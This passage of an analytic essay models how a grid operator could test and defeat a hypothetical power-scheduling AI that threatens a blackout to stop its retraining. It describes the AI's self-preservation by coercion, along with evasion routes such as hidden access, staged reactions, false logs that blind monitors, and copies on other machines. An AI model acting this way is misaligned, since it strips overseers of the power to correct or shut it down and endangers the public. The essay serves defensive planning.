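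The tactics can also fail without warning. Schelling thinks that the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He adds that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too small to bring an American response. He suggests that a government that can't define its limits exactly can still discourage small steps by gaining a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to. An erratic AI would also discourage small steps, without intending to. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of setting off a serious AI, and the operator thinks there is an 11% chance that its AI is serious. Ten steps then have an 18% chance of setting off the AI if it is serious, and an expected loss of about 2.

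The operator could also put pressure on the AI without doing what it has threatened to punish. Levy's (2008) review of George's work, *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, calls this "designing around" a threat. Schelling describes a case from June 1945, when French forces occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman instead told the French that their army would get no more supplies until it withdrew. This worked because the army depended completely on American supplies. The grid AI has threatened a blackout if retraining starts. The operator could take power stations away from it without starting retraining, and the AI depends on the operator for its data and its access to the grid.

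### What a partial shutdown can show

Tests of capability and resolve need different arrangements. To test for hidden capability, the operator blocks every instruction that the AI has permission to send, so that only the human schedulers control the power stations. If a breaker then opens without a human instruction, the AI may have a secret route to the equipment. To test resolve, the operator has to do something that the AI objects to while leaving it the means to do harm, because an AI without those means will do nothing, however willing it is.

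Blocking the AI's instructions also shows how much the grid depends on it. If people can run ten stations for a day with some extra fuel and no outages, that is evidence against a claim that the service will fail without the AI. But a test on one mild day shows little about how the schedulers would cope in a heatwave.

If the AI doesn't react, it may be unable or unwilling to cause a blackout, or it may not have noticed the test. It may be serious about the threat but have no use for the stations it lost. Or it may be waiting, because a small reaction would help engineers find its access without stopping the retraining. An AI that ignores ten small steps could still act near the deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's crisis games.

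A reaction is ambiguous too, because equipment fails by itself and inexperienced schedulers make mistakes. The operator can estimate how often this happens by checking how many past days with similar weather and demand had a fault that it would have mistaken for a reaction. It should include days when people ran the stations, or it may blame the AI for errors that people commonly make.

Working out the cause may take longer than the dispute allows, as it did with the Polish turbine. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify who was responsible.

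The operator should therefore decide before the test what will count as a reaction. For example, it could count only changes that happen within two hours of the handover, affect equipment the AI has no permission to touch, and are confirmed by instruments the AI can't alter. This would also exclude a bluffer's easiest tricks, such as setting off alarms or delaying a station it already controls.

### How much the test is worth

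After the AI's costly signal, the operator estimated about an 11% chance that the AI was serious. This is just above the critical risk of 10%, so without more evidence the operator should cancel the retraining and lose 10.

Suppose a serious AI would visibly react to the operator's test 70% of the time, and a chance fault would look like a reaction in 5% of tests on AIs that are not serious. Of every 1,100 AIs that send the costly signal, 120 are serious and 980 are not. Testing them all would produce 84 real reactions and 49 false ones, so a reaction raises the probability that an AI is serious from 11% to 84 out of 133, or 63%. The other 967 AIs would not react, and 36 of them are serious, so the absence of a reaction lowers the probability to 3.7%.

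The operator should give in if the AI reacts to the test and refuse if it stays silent. Averaged over all 1,100 AIs, cancelling after reactions adds 1.2 to the expected loss, and the blackouts caused by serious AIs that stayed silent add 3.3. The total is about 4.5, less than half the loss from cancelling without a test.

A smaller test might be much less useful. If a serious AI reacts to it only 20% of the time, no reaction leaves the estimate at 9.3%. This is below the threshold, so the operator should still refuse, but the test saves only about 0.6.

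| Test | Serious AIs that react | Estimate after silence | Estimate after a reaction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 10 |
| Large | 70% | 3.7% | 63% | 4.5 |
| Small | 20% | 9.3% | 33% | 9.4 |

These losses don't include harm from the test itself. Human schedulers may burn more fuel than the AI would and may make mistakes. If this harm adds 0.5 to the expected loss, the large test still saves about 5, but the small one saves only 0.1.

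The test might also provoke the blackout. Suppose 10% of serious AIs, half of those that react to the small test, respond by blacking out the region. The operator then knows that its AI is serious, and also cancels the retraining to prevent a second blackout. Since 11% of AIs are serious, this risk adds about 1.1 to the expected loss (11% × 10% × 100). That is more than the 0.6 the test saves, so the operator shouldn't run it. The small test is worth running only if it would provoke a blackout from fewer than about 6% of serious AIs. The large test would still be worth running if it provoked one from almost half of them, because its results are much more useful.

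This assumes that the AIs set off by the test would otherwise have given a milder sign. If they would otherwise have given no sign, the operator would have refused their demand and lost its grid anyway, so the test would mostly make the blackout happen sooner.

A test has no value if the operator would make the same decision whatever the result. Before the costly signal, the operator put the chance that its AI was serious at 2%. A reaction to the small test would have raised this to 7.5%, still below the critical risk, so the operator would have refused either way. A reaction to the large test would have raised it to 22%, enough to change the decision.

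The test's value also depends on whether the AI would keep its promise. If a serious AI would break its word half the time, giving way after a reaction protects the operator less, so the large test saves about 2.6 instead of 5.5.

The operator would have to guess the 70% figure, and the AI might change its behaviour if it knew how the operator would use the result. If every visible reaction led the operator to cancel, a serious AI would gain by always reacting, so silence would be stronger evidence of a bluff. But bluffers would gain by faking a reaction too. If staged reactions and chance faults together made 25% of bluffers appear to react, a reaction to the large test would raise the estimate only to 26%, and the expected loss would be 6.3. This is another reason to count only events that a bluffer couldn't cause.

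### Why the AI might react early

Each station the AI loses also reduces its ability to carry out the threat. Suppose it needs at least six of the region's ten largest stations to cause the week-long blackout, and the operator is taking them away one a day. After four days the AI has six left, so if it is going to carry out the threat, it must do so before it loses a fifth.

Governments sometimes reason this way. Levy notes that coercion is unlikely to work on a state that expects to lose power and responds by starting a preventive war. He also describes psychological evidence that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Nobody has shown that an AI scheduler would have this bias, but even one without it could see that its threat was about to expire.

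In an earlier example, a serious AI gained 40 if the operator cancelled the retraining and 5 if it caused a blackout after a refusal. With six stations left, it can take the 5 now, or wait and get either 40 or nothing. It should wait if it thinks the chance that the operator will give in before the next handover is more than one in eight. An operator that announces it will never compromise removes this reason to wait.

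Schelling warns that an enemy with no tolerable alternative may react like a trapped lion. An outside reviewer like the one in Gomez's experiments would give the AI an alternative.

The operator could also take control of five stations at once, so that the AI can no longer carry out its threat by the time it learns of the handover. Schelling makes the related point that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who decides to defy it a reason to begin with an all-out attack, because a smaller attack would bring the same punishment. If the grid AI would treat the slightest interference as the start of retraining, starting small doesn't make the operator any safer. But a large step works only if the operator knows which stations the AI needs and the AI has no hidden access to others.

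An automatic trigger could fire even if the AI understood that the operator was running a test. A trigger set off by the start of a retraining job wouldn't respond to the loss of a power station, but one set off by losing contact with the AI might fire during a brief disconnection as well as a permanent shutdown. Telling the AI about the test wouldn't prevent this if the AI had really given up the power to cancel the trigger.

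The operator should therefore search for triggers first. During the test, it should leave the AI running and receiving data, and block only its outgoing instructions. This avoids the most obvious way of setting off a trigger, but an accident is still possible because a trigger might depend on those instructions.

### Designing the test

A larger test is more useful but also more dangerous, a trade-off that *Threading the Needle* also describes in nuclear crises. On the grid, however, a test that matters a great deal to the AI may barely affect customers, and the operator should look for tests like this. For example, taking away the AI's authority over maintenance for a month would leave everyone's electricity on, but it could threaten the AI's position more than an hour's power cut in one town.

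It should also be able to undo the test quickly if the grid becomes unstable, by having an older scheduling program ready to run and setting voltage and frequency limits beyond which the test ends. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents involving AI, similar to those that halt trading when a stock market falls. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he recommends a planned series of escalating measures, because such an AI adapts to each response. A partial shutdown may need both, since testing a hostile AI can still cause an ordinary accident.

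Even if the test can be undone, the operator doesn't have to give the AI its old authority back. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat recreates the original situation, and that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines. If human schedulers are running five stations safely when the test ends, the operator could leave them in charge. If the operator does return the stations to the AI, it should first check for new accounts and unfamiliar programs. But an AI that expects never to get its stations back has more reason to react early.

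The order of the steps matters for the same reason. The operator could begin by looking for hidden access at a few stations on a day of low demand, when a fault would do the least harm. Then it could take over the systems the AI would need to cause a long blackout, moving as many to human control in a single step as people can safely run. It would retrain the AI last. Taking over the least important stations first would give the AI time to prepare while it still controls most of the system, even though that order seems more cautious.

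Hospitals, neighbouring grids and repair crews need advance notice of the test, and the operator should give it through channels the AI can't read. Deciding whether to tell the AI is harder. If it knows a test is coming, it is less likely to mistake the handover for the start of retraining. But an AI that is bluffing could use the notice to stage a reaction, and one with real access could use it to hide that access.

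As a compromise, the operator could tell the AI that short tests will take place on some days during the next month, and have staff choose the days by drawing lots. The days without tests would then provide a fair comparison, because neither the weather nor the AI would have influenced the choice. The operator could instead disguise the test as routine maintenance, but this is unlikely to fool an AI that plans the maintenance itself.

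Preparing to run the grid by hand could help more than any of these choices. Suppose trained schedulers and crews could shorten the blackout enough to reduce its harm from 100 to 40. The critical risk would rise from 10% to 25%, so an operator who estimates the risk at 11% should refuse even without a test. Its expected loss would be about 4.4, slightly below the 4.5 it would face with the large test and no preparation. Adding the large test would lower the loss to about 2.5, because silence in response to the test would make refusing safer.

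Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument for society as a whole. Officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know people can cope with the effects. An AI considering resistance would also be less certain of success. But preparations that begin after the threat could look to the AI like the first step in taking over from it, which is another reason for the operator to start training its staff when it installs the AI.

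### Cutting the power to a rogue AI

A partial shutdown is possible only if the operator controls the computers the AI runs on, or at least the AI's connection to the grid. In an October 2026 paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues consider what American authorities could do about an AI that has escaped such control. They list six responses in order of escalation and put cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly.

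| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
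| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centres | They miss one connection, or the law gives no clear power |
| 6. Cut the electricity supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

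Revoking the grid AI's permissions, even for a day, is a limited form of the second step. The operator can do this without a court order or anyone else's help, as long as it knows every account the AI can use.

Colgan and colleagues think that authorities would cut the electricity only after other steps had failed. Those steps could fail because the developer won't or can't act, because the AI has turned the developer's own systems against it, or because nobody agrees quickly enough that the AI is out of control. They point out that a capable AI could cause all of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The grid AI's message is an attempt at this kind of coercion, and it succeeds if the managers are afraid to use controls that still work.

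In the paper's illustrative scenario, an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, while giving its owner false logs, so the owner's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The AI could mislead the grid operator in the same way if the operator relied on the AI's data to judge the result of a partial shutdown.

The legal route would be slow. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that the rules for the American grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the process could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order, and that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles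 in a civilisational emergency. They are concerned about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines, where the danger might not seem great enough to justify breaking the law.

Cutting the supply from the grid might not turn the computers off either. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that in July the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their own generators, leaving more grid power for residents' air conditioning. The same generators could keep an AI running after a utility disconnected the building, so somebody at the site would have to stop them too.

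The grid operator has an additional problem because it would have to cut the supply itself, and its AI decides which power stations run. Staff should be able to disconnect the AI's building by hand, without sending an instruction through the scheduler. If the AI runs on a supplier's computers outside the region, the operator can cancel its access to the grid but can't switch it off. The operator should agree with the supplier in advance who can order a shutdown and how quickly the supplier will act.

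Developers are trying to build faster controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful AI system may run across many computers, so no single switch would turn it off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it wanted to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could act much sooner than a court. But if such a procedure switched off a power scheduler without warning, the operator would lose the AI before human schedulers were ready, and the sudden loss of contact might set off a hidden trigger. A utility should ask whether its supplier has such a procedure and make sure that people take control before the AI is shut down.

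DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two American legislators, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, also proposed a government kill switch when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to stop it. On a power grid, a federal order to stop the AI would achieve little if the utility had no one who could run the stations afterwards.

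If an AI had spread around the world, only much more destructive options would remain. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three for use against an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat: shutting down the global internet, deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. He chose options that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. None is certain to work, and all could do great harm to people who depend on the same networks and equipment.

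Gruetzemacher puts the deliberate shutdown of power and production in his most severe class of response, which accepts catastrophic damage to prevent existential damage. He notes that losing power could cut off people's life-support equipment. These measures would make no sense in a dispute over retraining one region's scheduler, because an electromagnetic pulse could cause a longer blackout than the one the AI has threatened. Cancelling the AI's permissions or shutting down the model would be more proportionate, but both become less reliable once the AI has copied itself to machines the operator doesn't control.
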